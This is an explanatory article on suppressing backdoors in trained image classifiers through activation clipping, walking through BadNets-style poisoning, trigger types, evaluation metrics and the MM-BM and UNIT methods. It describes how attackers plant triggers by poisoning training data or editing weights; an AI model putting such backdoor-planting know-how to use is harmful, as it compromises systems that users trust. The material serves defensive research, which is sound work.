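# Removing backdoors from trained neural networks without retraining

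## What a backdoor is and what removing one requires

A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained neural network. The network behaves as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. Researchers have studied backdoors mostly in image classifiers, where that output is usually a single class, called the target class. The network then assigns an image with the trigger to the target class instead of its true class, called the source class.

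Backdoors are a practical worry because many people who use a neural network did not train it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it labels a large set of examples correctly. This takes so much data and computing power that users often pay someone else to do it or download a finished network. A user who suspects a backdoor could train a replacement from scratch, but would need the resources they lacked in the first place. Researchers have therefore looked for repairs that need less data and computing power. Activation clipping caps how strongly each internal unit can respond, pruning switches units off, and fine-tuning briefly continues the training on a few trusted examples.

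### How a backdoor gets in

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps the same small pattern on each copy, changes the copies' labels to the target class and adds them to the training set. A network trained on this set learns both the ordinary task and the link between the pattern and the target label.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They ran the attack for all 90 pairs of source and target digit. A network without a backdoor classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly, and the backdoored networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher. The backdoored networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered digits. The team then tried American traffic signs, with a yellow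 square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. It also labelled a photograph of a real stop sign near their office, with a Post-it note stuck on it, as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The user in this scenario tests the network on images they held back and accepts it only if its accuracy is high enough. This test doesn't expose the attack because none of those images contains the trigger.

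Much of the later work on repair uses a smaller version of the same attack on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes. In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) stamped a 3-by-3-pixel patch at one fixed position and used all nine non-target classes as source classes. On average, their backdoored networks put 99.41% of patched images in the target class. These networks also labelled 91.63% of clean images correctly, no worse than the 91.41% for unattacked networks.

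Poisoning the training data is only one way to plant a backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, separates attackers who can only plant training data from those who also control the training itself. The second group can optimise the trigger and the weights together, which allows much subtler triggers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third group, who edit the weights of a finished network, for instance by tampering with a published file.

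A backdoor can also survive some further training. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained its last layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded network might. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. In a network without a backdoor that was retrained the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

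### What a trigger can look like

Most newer attacks keep the basic scheme and change the trigger, either to make it harder for people to see or to break an assumption that some defence relies on. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested their activation-clipping repair on 14 attacks that together cover the following kinds.

- A patch replaces a small block of pixels with a fixed pattern, as in BadNets.
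- A blend mixes a pattern into the image at low opacity, so that the original pixels show through.
- Warping, which the WaNet attack uses, bends the whole image slightly and smoothly and adds no pattern.
- An input-specific trigger comes from a second neural network that generates a different pattern for each image.
- An image filter changes the look of the whole picture, as Instagram filters do.
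- A reflection overlays a second picture, as if the photographer had stood behind a window.
- A faint global pattern changes pixels across the entire image by a tiny amount. Wang and colleagues use a chessboard that shifts values by 3 on a scale of 255.
- A clean-label attack is a method of poisoning and can use several of the triggers above. The attacker alters only training images that already belong to the target class and leaves their correct labels in place. One version first distorts those images so that their real features become hard to learn from, which pushes the network to rely on the trigger.

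A single formula covers the patch and the blend. Let $x$ be the image, $u$ the pattern, $m$ a mask that is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ the opacity. With multiplication pixel by pixel, the triggered image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \alpha m)\odot x + \alpha m \odot u.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the pattern completely covers the pixels, so it is a patch. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for their blend. A faint global pattern is simpler. The attacker adds a small fixed amount $v$ to the pixels and clips any value that leaves the permitted range.

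### The parts of a network that a repair can touch

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. Its output is its activation. For a whole layer,

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_{i-1}$ holds the activations of the layer before, $w_i$ the weights and $b_i$ the constants. The usual choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and lets positive values through unchanged. A ReLU neuron therefore has a floor at zero and no ceiling. Clipping supplies the ceiling: for a neuron with activation $a$ and bound $z$, the next layer receives $\min(a, z)$.

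Image networks consist largely of convolutional layers, in which small sets of weights, called filters, slide across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map, or channel. The first layer of the digit network in BadNets has 16 filters, each with a map of 24 by 24 positions, so it produces 9,216 activations per image. Methods differ on what they treat as one neuron. Wang and colleagues use the same bound for every position in a feature map, which would mean 16 bounds for that layer, whereas Cheng and colleagues allow a separate bound at each position.

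The last layer gives each class a raw score, its logit. A further function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the largest logit wins. If $g_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for input $x$, the margin of that class is

$$g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x).$$

Suppose a network gives an image of a sign logits of 9 for "speed limit", 4 for "stop" and 1 for "warning". The margin of "speed limit" is 9 − 4 = 5, and the margin of "stop" is 4 − 9 = −5. A trigger tends to increase both the margin of the target class and certain activations inside the network, and some repairs act on the margin directly.

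### What the defender has

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defender who must work with a finished network. The defender has the network, including its weights, and can gather a small set of trusted images from every class. They have no access to the training set, because the vendor keeps it private or the system is so old that nobody can find it. They know nothing about the trigger. They also have no clean network for the same task; if they did, they could use that instead.

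The size of a "small" clean set varies between papers. The clipping method in *MM-BD* worked against several triggers with 20 images per class, or 200 images for CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues allow 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. This makes the defender's task easier than it sounds, both because of the number of images and because they match what the network learned from. A real defender who has never seen the training data must collect similar images and hope they are close enough.

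The defender also does not know whether the network has a backdoor. A cautious user would repair every network they download, and if backdoors are rare, most of those repairs would lower accuracy without removing a backdoor. The repair by Cheng and colleagues lowered the accuracy of six clean networks by 0.32 to 2.83 percentage points. MMAC, one of the two methods that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 networks from 91.41% to 87.47%.

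### How researchers score a repair

Three percentages describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images from other classes that it assigns to the target class. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that it assigns to their source class.

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes. A researcher first runs all 1,000 without the trigger, then stamps the trigger on the 900 outside the target class and runs those.

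| Outcome | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images with the correct label (of 1,000) | 920 | 890 |
| Triggered images in the target class (of 900) | 891 | 27 |
| Triggered images in their source class (of 900) | 6 | 603 |
| Triggered images in some other wrong class (of 900) | 3 | 270 |

The repair lowers clean accuracy from 92% to 89% and the ASR from 99% to 3%, but recovered accuracy is only 67%. The ASR makes the repair look better than it is because it measures only how often triggered images are classified as the attacker's target class. Here, 270 of the triggered images, or 30%, were assigned to a class that was neither the target nor the correct one. For example, a stop sign that the network used to classify as a speed limit sign might now be classified as a warning sign, which is still an error.

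Real repairs show the same pattern. MMDF, the other method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs the original and the clipped network side by side. Against the faint chessboard, it reduced the average ASR to 0.45%, but recovered accuracy was only 67.35%. Nearly a third of the triggered images went to a wrong class other than the target, although MMDF labelled 89.12% of clean images correctly. Against the patch, recovered accuracy was 86.01%. The low ASR is partly explained by the fact that MMDF rules out the original network's chosen class when it flags an input as suspicious. A flagged image with the trigger can then hardly be assigned to the target class, however badly the clipped network classifies the rest of the picture. The chessboard also remains in the picture after the repair and can still disturb the features of the source class.

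Researchers do not agree on which result counts as success. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues require a repaired network to assign triggered images to their source class. Cheng and colleagues require only that it stop choosing the target class. They report only clean accuracy and ASR, so their very low ASRs don't show how many triggered images the network classifies correctly. Wang and colleagues call the recovered accuracy on triggered inputs PACC, Wu and colleagues call it robust accuracy, and *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which concerns language models, calls it poisoned accuracy.

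Abbasi and colleagues' formula for attack success rate (ASR) averages over the whole test set, including the target class. With ten classes of equal size, a perfectly accurate network with no backdoor would therefore score 10%, because it labels the target-class images correctly. Excluding those images from the average avoids this.

Measuring any of these scores except clean accuracy requires the trigger. The defender doesn't have it, so checking a repair is much harder for them than for researchers, who planted the backdoor themselves.

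### What "without retraining" means

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the clean set, changing the weights, and can in principle alter every part of the network. Pruning removes a neuron or sets its output to zero and leaves the remaining weights unchanged, although one well-known method, Fine-Pruning, then fine-tunes the network. Clipping keeps every neuron and weight but limits how large the activations can be.

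"Without retraining" means that the weights stay frozen, though the bounds on activations can still be learned. A defender can set the bounds with plain statistics, for instance at the average clean activation plus a few standard deviations. The stronger methods then optimise them by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a network's weights, which repeatedly measures the error and adjusts each bound slightly to reduce it. The digit network in BadNets has about 280,000 weights, but with one bound for each feature map and one for each neuron in its hidden fully connected layer, clipping would have only 560 numbers to learn. That is presumably one reason why a couple of hundred images can be enough.

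Because clipping doesn't change the weights, the backdoor remains in the model file. Anyone who removes the bounds gets back the original network with its backdoor, so "suppression" would be a more accurate word for clipping than "removal". Leaving the weights unchanged also lets the defender undo a bad repair immediately or combine clipping with fine-tuning.

The choice between clipping and pruning depends on neurons that serve both the normal task and the backdoor, which Cheng and colleagues call hybrid neurons. Pruning a hybrid neuron removes its contribution to the normal task, but leaving it unchanged can keep the backdoor working. Clipping limits the neuron's activation, which can remove the part of the response that only the trigger produces if the trigger drives the neuron higher than clean images do.

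## Why triggers push neurons beyond their normal range

Clipping relies on the trigger pushing some neurons' activations unusually high. A trigger is likely to do this because it has to outweigh the evidence for the correct label. For example, a stop sign with a yellow square on it still has the shape, colour and lettering of a stop sign, but the backdoored network has to label it as a speed-limit sign, so the square must affect the output more than those features combined.

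In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues explain how a small pattern can have so much influence. The attacker puts the same pattern in every poisoned image, but the ordinary features of a class vary a lot. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed from different angles and in different light. Because the pattern is a more reliable cue than any of these features, the network learns it from relatively few examples and relies on it too heavily, which is a form of overfitting. Wang and colleagues expect neurons that support the target class to produce abnormally large activations, which raise its logit, and the logits of all the other classes to fall. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, add that ReLU neurons allow such large activations because their output has no upper limit.

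*MM-BD* argues that this applies even to input-specific triggers, because their patterns still share features and have similar representations in the network's inner layers. The same overfitting can arise without an attacker, for instance when all the images of a class closely resemble each other or one class far outnumbers the rest in the training set. A network with abnormally large activations therefore doesn't necessarily have a backdoor.

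### How far a trigger must shift the scores

Wang and colleagues work the argument out for a very simple classifier with no hidden layers, in which the logit of class $c$ is $g_c(x) = w_c \cdot x$. They assume that the classifier gives every training image its training label with a margin of at least $\tau$, and that this includes the poisoned images. Take a clean image $x_s$ from source class $s$, and a copy $x_s + v$ to which the attacker has added the trigger $v$ and given the target label $t$. For the clean image,

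$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x_s \geq \tau,$$

and for the copy with the trigger,

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot (x_s + v) \geq \tau.$$

Adding the two lines cancels $x_s$ and leaves

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \geq 2\tau.$$

Suppose a clean stop sign gets a logit of 9 for "stop" and 4 for "speed limit", so that "stop" leads by 5. To put "speed limit" ahead by 5, the trigger must shift the difference between the two logits by 10, because it also has to cancel the original lead.

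The derivation assumes that the classifier is linear, that the trigger adds to the pixels, and that training has achieved the full margin on both versions of the image. A patch doesn't fit the second assumption, because it covers part of the picture and so removes some of the evidence for the source class. Wang, Miller and Kesidis extend the result to deep networks by treating the network as roughly linear close to the clean image. The condition becomes

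$$v \cdot \nabla (g_t - g_s)(x_s) > 2\tau,$$

where the gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast the difference between the logits changes as each pixel changes. This only holds approximately, and only for small additive triggers.

The inequality is also not specific to backdoors, because the same two steps work for a pair of clean images. Swapping a stop sign for a speed-limit sign shifts the difference by at least $2\tau$ too. The trigger is unusual because one small, fixed pattern produces that shift on almost any image. The $2\tau$ minimum is higher than the $\tau$ that the classifier guarantees for ordinary images, but a higher minimum for the target class doesn't show that its largest margin is higher than those of the other classes, so an experiment is needed to test that.

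Wang and colleagues ran an experiment on artificial data simple enough to plot in full. Each input was a point on a plane and belonged to one of three classes, with 500 training points per class. They spread each class over many clusters to imitate the variety of real images. One attack added 10 poisoned points labelled as class 3, and another added 100. The resulting networks, each with three hidden layers, classified nearly 91% of clean test points correctly, and the attacks succeeded on 92% and 99% of triggered points, respectively. When they plotted the margin of each class across the plane, class 3 had an abnormally large maximum in both networks. The effect was clearer with 100 poisoned points, as one would expect if repetition causes it. These are two small networks with two-dimensional inputs, however, and the plots show their outputs rather than the activity of their neurons.

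Wang and colleagues tested for the second effect, the fall in the other logits, on CIFAR-10. The trigger for their backdoored network was a single brightened pixel, and the target class was "deer". They searched for an input that made the "deer" logit as large as possible, then did the same with a clean network. The other nine logits were much lower in the backdoored network, although the search was not designed to lower them.

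They also trained five backdoored networks with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training and limits how much the network can learn from any one example. The margins of all classes shrank, but the target class still stood out in all five networks. Differential privacy also reduced accuracy on clean images to about 58%.

### From scores to individual neurons

Clipping acts on neurons, so it matters how a shift in the logits divides among them. In almost any deep classifier the last step is linear: the logits are weighted sums of the activations in the last hidden layer, plus a constant for each class. The derivation therefore holds exactly there. If $\Delta a$ is the change that the trigger causes in those activations, $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the last layer's weights, and the network classifies both versions of the image with a margin of at least $\tau$, then

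$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot \Delta a \geq 2\tau.$$

The left side is a sum over every neuron in the layer, so many combinations of changes can give the same total. Suppose the total has to be 10. One neuron can produce it by rising 5, if its weight for the target class is 2 higher than its weight for the source class. So can 400 neurons that each rise 0.25, if each has a weight difference of 0.1. An upper bound would probably limit the single large increase, but the 400 small ones could be indistinguishable from normal differences between images. The trigger can also add to the total by lowering neurons that support the source class, and an upper bound can't raise them again. So the $2\tau$ result doesn't imply that any one neuron leaves its normal range.

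The change in a single neuron has a name, trigger-activated change or TAC. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, defined it for a whole channel. If $F_k(x)$ is the feature map of channel $k$ for image $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger, then over a set $D$ of test images

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lVert F_k(x) - F_k(\delta(x)) \rVert_2.$$

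The double bars stand for the Euclidean length of the difference, so a channel whose activation falls scores as high as one whose activation rises by the same amount. Zheng and colleagues calculated TAC for ResNet-18, a common image network, after training it on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger. In some layers, a few channels had far higher TAC than the rest, which fits the idea that a small group of neurons carries the backdoor.

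However, a high TAC alone doesn't make a neuron easy to clip. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10 on clean images. A trigger that moves it from 2 to 7 causes a large change but keeps it within that range, so a bound of 10 would have no effect. The bound would clip the activation if the trigger moved it from 9 to 12, even though that change is smaller.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use a signed version of TAC, the activation with the trigger minus the activation without it. They agree that a trigger strongly activates certain neurons, but argue that its effect on the last hidden layer is small because attackers keep their triggers inconspicuous. A network can amplify a faint pattern as it passes through the layers, so an inconspicuous trigger need not have a small effect,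 but their measurements give the argument some support. For each class, they calculated the smallest single change to the last hidden layer that would make the network assign every clean image to that class. For the target class of a backdoored ResNet-18, this change closely resembled the real TAC. A trigger may therefore succeed by moving the activations in an efficient direction, even if it doesn't move them far.

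### Measurements across eleven attacks

The broadest evidence for abnormally high activations comes from *UNIT*, in which Cheng and colleagues compared a clean ResNet-18 with versions backdoored by eleven of their 14 attacks, all trained on CIFAR-10. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to a network's output, to find the 1% of neurons in each network's twelfth layer that mattered most for triggered images. They then recorded these neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, used principal component analysis to compress them into a few combined measurements, and plotted the results.

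In every backdoored network, the two groups of images separated, and Cheng and colleagues report much higher activations for the triggered ones. The clean network had no trigger of its own, so they stamped the BadNets patch on its images, and the two groups were indistinguishable. This suggests that the patch shifts activations only in a network that has learned to respond to it.

The comparison is less conclusive for those of the eleven attacks that use image filters or reflections. These change the whole picture and might shift activations even in a clean network, but the clean network was tested only with the small patch. The neurons were also chosen using SHAP because they contributed most when the trigger was present, which makes a clear difference more likely. A plot of combined measurements can show that two groups differ without showing how far any one neuron exceeds its clean maximum.

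Both TAC and this use of SHAP also require triggered images, but a defender doesn't have the trigger and so can't tell in advance which neurons to clip. Clipping methods therefore set bounds on neurons throughout a layer and use clean images to decide how tight each bound can be.

### Neurons that do both jobs

Cheng and colleagues argue that advanced attacks hide much of the backdoor in hybrid neurons, which also process ordinary features. If the backdoor had its own neurons and the defender could find them, pruning them would be enough, and bounding every neuron would be unnecessary.

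Suppose a hybrid neuron outputs between 0 and 6 on clean images. One image produces 3, and adding the trigger raises this to 13. Pruning the neuron sets its output to 0 on every image, so its useful signal is lost too. Clipping the output at 6 leaves clean images unchanged and reduces 13 to 6. That removes most of the trigger's effect, but the neuron still outputs twice as much as it should. Many neurons at their upper bounds could together keep some of the backdoor working, so some later methods correct the whole distribution of activations.

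Showing directly that a neuron is hybrid is difficult. In *Improved Activation Clipping*, Wang and colleagues recorded the highest activation in each feature map and found maps with high values for both clean and triggered images. They concluded that ordinary classification and the backdoor share these maps. But a triggered image still contains nearly all of its ordinary content, so a neuron with no part in the backdoor would also respond strongly to both kinds of image.

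Experiments that disable neurons are more informative. Cheng and colleagues applied RNP, a pruning method, to a network with a reflection backdoor and gradually removed more neurons. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate fell together, and no setting removed the backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy. Hybrid neurons would explain this, but pruning the wrong neurons could produce a similar curve.

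In another test, they kept their own procedure for setting bounds but replaced any activation above its bound with zero. Over six attacks, the average attack success rate was 15.19% with zeroing and 5.60% with ordinary clipping. Clean accuracy was also slightly worse with zeroing, at 90.92% compared with 91.70%. The difference in success rate was large for the reflection attack, at 23.89% with zeroing and 6.63% with clipping. Presumably zeroing reduces accuracy on clean images so much that the procedure, which limits the loss of accuracy, has to set looser bounds, and these leave more of the backdoor intact.

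### Triggers that raise activations only slightly

The faint chessboard, which brightens every other pixel by 3 on a scale of 255, is the clearest counterexample to the premise that triggers push neurons beyond their normal range. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues calculated bounds for the first convolutional layer twice, once from clean images and once from triggered images with the target label. The second set indicates how active each neuron has to be for the backdoor to work. Some neurons needed much higher bounds in the second set when the trigger was a patch, but the two sets differed far less when it was the chessboard. After clipping with 20 clean images per class, the patch attack succeeded 1.8% of the time and the chessboard attack 99.5%.

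The chessboard and one-pixel triggers are nearly the same size, so the chessboard isn't simply a weaker trigger. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the chessboard's Euclidean length over a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.46. The one-pixel trigger, which brightens a single pixel by 75 on the scale of 255, has a length of about 0.51. Yet clipping reduced the success rate of the one-pixel attack from 91.3% to 9.0%.

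The two triggers differ mainly in how they spread that change. A 3 by 3 filter covers at most five of the pixels that the chessboard brightens, so the chessboard raises the filter's total input in each colour by at most 15. The single pixel raises it by 75. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network learns the chessboard through moderate changes in many neurons, much like the 400 small increases in the example above. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers clipped only three layers near the input, and small changes there could still add up to large ones deeper in the network.

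The chessboard does clearly affect the output. Wang and colleagues' detector looks for a class whose largest possible margin is far above those of the others. It identified the correct target class in 26 of 30 networks with a chessboard backdoor for one source class, and in 27 of 30 where all the other classes were source classes. It also wrongly flagged 4 of 30 clean networks. Most of the chessboard networks thus had an abnormal margin even though their early neurons stayed close to their normal range. For this reason, some later clipping methods choose their bounds to limit the margin itself.

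## Setting a limit for each neuron

A bound that is too high leaves the trigger working, while one that is too low stops the neuron from doing its ordinary job.

An invented example with four neurons shows how much the exact limit matters. On clean images, each neuron has a mean activation of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and each feeds into the target logit with a weight of 0.8. A clean stop sign therefore gets a target logit of about 4 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 3.2, below its source logit of 6. The trigger drives all four neurons to 3.0 and doesn't change the source logit.

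| Bound on each neuron | Activation with the trigger | Target logit | Source logit | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 9.6 | 6 | Target |
| 2.2 (mean plus 4 standard deviations) | 2.2 | 7.04 | 6 | Target |
| 1.6 (mean plus 2 standard deviations) | 1.6 | 5.12 | 6 | Source |

Clipping at 2.2 lowers the target logit by more than 2.5, but the attack succeeds anyway. The model classifies the sign correctly only if the bound is below 1.875, about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. The defender can't calculate this threshold without the trigger. Even with a bound of 1.6, the source logit is only 0.88 above the target logit, compared with 2.8 on the clean sign. If the trigger also lowered the source logit from 6 to 5, the attack would succeed at 1.6 too.

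### The same rule for every neuron

The simplest way to set the bounds uses only two statistics. The defender runs the clean images through the network and records the mean activation $\mu_k$ and the standard deviation $s_k$ of each neuron $k$. The neuron's bound is then

$$B_k = \mu_k + z\,s_k,$$

where $z$ is a number of standard deviations and has the same value for every neuron. This rule needs no labels and no optimisation. It also switches off any ReLU neuron that stays at zero on the whole clean set, because its mean, its standard deviation and therefore its bound are all zero.

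Cheng and colleagues tested the rule against DFST, an attack that uses a neural network to make pictures look sunlit. The attacker also trains the backdoored network not to rely on the simplest features of that look, so that it learns more complex ones. The trigger worked on 99.77% of images in the ResNet-18 they attacked. With $z = 3.5$, the clipped network kept about 90% clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 20% of the time. Lowering $z$ to 1.5 reduced the attack success rate to 4% but also reduced clean accuracy to 40%. The 4% is hard to interpret because a network guessing at random among ten classes would have an attack success rate of about 10%.

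Describing these settings by their $z$ values is safer than using percentiles. Cheng and colleagues equate $z = 3$ with the 98th percentile, but on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, that they assume, it is about the 99.87th, and the 98th percentile is close to $z = 2$. Activations after a ReLU don't follow a bell curve anyway, because many are exactly zero and the others can have a long upper tail. On a bell curve, $z = 3.5$ would clip only about one clean activation in 4,300. The network in the test still lost two or three percentage points of accuracy at that setting, which suggests that the rule clipped useful activations more often than that.

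A hypothetical neuron outputs 5 on every picture of a bird and 0 on everything else. If one image in ten shows a bird, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5. With $z = 3$, the bound is 5 and the neuron works as before. With $z = 1.5$, the bound is 2.75, so clipping removes nearly half of the neuron's output on every bird picture. The neuron reaches three standard deviations above its mean on 10% of images, far more often than it would if its activations followed a bell curve.

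Other neurons could tolerate a much lower $z$. A neuron whose activations all lie close to its mean, or one that matters little for classification, might lose its highest values without affecting accuracy. Neurons also differ in how much they contribute to the backdoor, which is Cheng and colleagues' main reason for rejecting a uniform rule. Ideally, the defender would set tight bounds where the backdoor is active and loose ones where ordinary classification needs high activations, which a single $z$ can't do. However, the test covers only one network and one fairly sophisticated attack, and the uniform rule may work better against a simple patch that drives the activations of a few neurons very high.

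### MM-BM and the lowest workable bounds

In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues treat the choice of bounds as an optimisation problem. Their clipping method, Maximum-Margin-based Backdoor Mitigation or MM-BM, looks for the lowest bounds at which the network still classifies enough of the clean set correctly. Let $B_l$ be the list of bounds in layer $l$, $D$ the clean set, and $\bar{g}_c(x; B)$ the logit of class $c$ after clipping. The problem is then

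$$\min_B \sum_l \lVert B_l \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[y = \arg\max_c \bar{g}_c(x; B)\big] \geq \pi.$$

The Euclidean length of each list is large when its bounds are high. The sum in the condition on the right counts the clean images that the clipped network labels correctly. These must make up at least a fraction $\pi$ of all the clean images, and Wang and colleagues set $\pi$ at 0.95.

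Gradient descent can't use this condition directly. A tiny change to a bound usually leaves every predicted class as it was, so the accuracy gives no hint of which way to move. MM-BM therefore minimises a loss that changes smoothly:

$$L = \frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{c}\big[\bar{g}_c(x; B) - g_c(x)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_l \lVert B_l \rVert_2,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The first term measures how far clipping shifts the logits of clean images from their original values. The second is a penalty on high bounds, and its weight $\lambda$ determines how hard the optimisation pushes them down.

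The loss compares the clipped network with the original one, so it doesn't use the labels of the clean images, which the defender needs only to check accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that keeping the logits stable helps preserve accuracy and avoids overfitting. They mention the risk that a loss rewarding correct labels could keep increasing the logit of the labelled class on a few hundred images without improving accuracy on new ones. This is plausible with only 20 images per class.

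The procedure adjusts $\lambda$ automatically, starting from about 0.1. Every bound starts at about 100, far above ordinary activations, so clipping initially changes nothing. After each update of the bounds, the procedure measures the clipped network's accuracy on the clean set. If the accuracy is at least $\pi$, it multiplies $\lambda$ by a fixed factor greater than 1, and otherwise it divides $\lambda$ by the same factor. The aim is to finish with the lowest bounds that kept accuracy at or above $\pi$.

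The published pseudocode appears to contain a misprint in the step that saves the best bounds, where it compares the saved bounds with the starting ones. Code that followed it literally would save the first acceptable set and never replace it, even though those bounds would probably still be close to 100 and have no effect. Comparing the saved bounds with the current ones instead would avoid this problem.

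Setting $\pi$ to 0.95 also needs care. The backdoored CIFAR-10 networks in these experiments classify about 91% of test images correctly, so most of them would miss the 95% requirement on 200 new images of the same kind, even before any clipping. The procedure would then keep reducing $\lambda$ and might never find bounds to save. The requirement makes more sense if the clean images resemble the training images, on which the network is usually more accurate. With new images, a defender would have to measure the network's accuracy first and set $\pi$ slightly below it.

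The factor that changes $\lambda$ matters less. Wang and colleagues tried several values and found that larger ones required fewer passes through the clean set, although very large ones made the repair worse. They recommend a small factor when the defender has no separate validation images.

MM-BM learns only one bound per feature map, because activations from the same filter should cover the same range. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Wang and colleagues bounded only the first, fifth and ninth convolutional layers. In a standard ResNet-18 these have 64, 64 and 128 channels, which makes 256 bounds in total. The optimisation took about 25 seconds.

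With 20 clean images per class, MM-BM did well against most of the triggers. For a single-colour patch that worked on all source classes, it reduced the average ASR from 98.4% to 5.0% and clean accuracy from 91.4% to 89.8%. When the same kind of patch worked on only one source class, the average ASR after the repair was 12.2%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 percentage points between networks. With an average that low, a spread that large means at least one network kept an ASR above 30%, and a defender who repairs a single network could have that one.

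Results on other datasets also varied by trigger. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the repair reduced the ASR of a patch trigger from 97.8% to 1.3% and lowered accuracy only from 58.6% to 58.0%. On German traffic signs, it reduced the ASR of the one-pixel trigger from 99.2% to 26.8%.

MM-BM doesn't need to know the target class, although Wang and colleagues present it as a step to take after their detector has found a backdoor. They also tested it on ten networks in which every class was the target of a different trigger. After clipping, the average ASR was 1.7%, with 89.3% clean accuracy. They report that the method was the runner-up in the first IEEE Trojan Removal Competition.

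### How UNIT tightens its bounds

UNIT, which Cheng and colleagues presented at ECCV in 2024, combines the two approaches. It uses means and standard deviations to find a starting point, then optimises the bounds one by one. Unlike MM-BM, it sets aside some clean images to check accuracy. With the paper's default settings for CIFAR-10, the procedure is as follows.

1. Split the 2,500 clean images four to one, into 2,000 for optimising the bounds and 500 for validation.
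2. Measure the original network's accuracy on the 500 validation images.
3. Set each neuron's bound at its mean activation plus four standard deviations. Save these bounds as the best so far, and set the penalty weight $\alpha$ to 0.001.
4. Calculate the loss on the images for optimisation.
5. Adjust every bound slightly to reduce the loss, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001.
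6. Measure the clipped network's accuracy on the validation images. If it is more than 2 percentage points below the original accuracy, halve $\alpha$. Otherwise, double it.
7. If the accuracy loss is within 2 points and the sum of the bounds is smaller than that of the saved set, save the current bounds instead.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 about 50 times, then clip the network with the saved bounds.

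The loss in step 4 is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CE}\big(M_B(x_i), y_i\big) + \alpha \lVert B \rVert_1,$$

where $n$ is the number of images for optimisation, $M_B$ is the clipped network and $y_i$ is the correct label of image $x_i$. CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. $\lVert B \rVert_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the bounds. After a ReLU, the bounds start at or above zero, so this is simply their sum.

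The gradient shows how this loss produces a different limit for each neuron. If a clean image's activation is below the bound, a small change to the bound has no effect on that image. A bound that no clean image reaches therefore doesn't affect the cross-entropy at all, and the penalty alone pushes it down. Once some images reach it, further tightening changes how the network classifies them. For a fixed $\alpha$, the two forces balance where

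$$-\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial B_k} = \alpha,$$

with CE now standing for the average cross-entropy. At this point, lowering the bound slightly further would add as much to the cross-entropy as it would take off the penalty. The uniform rule places every bound the same number of standard deviations above the mean, whereas UNIT tries to tighten each one until a further reduction would cost the same in classification. The bound of the hypothetical bird neuron would probably stay high because lowering it makes birds harder to recognise. The four neurons in the first example start at a bound of 2.2. If clean classification doesn't depend on their highest activations, the penalty could take them down to 1.6 and so restore the correct class.

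However, UNIT does not measure the backdoor. It tightens the bounds as far as the accuracy limit permits, whether or not the network has a backdoor, and the final bounds may still be too loose to stop one. If clean classification needed activations of up to 2.0 from the four neurons, UNIT might stop tightening at 2.0, and the attack would still succeed.

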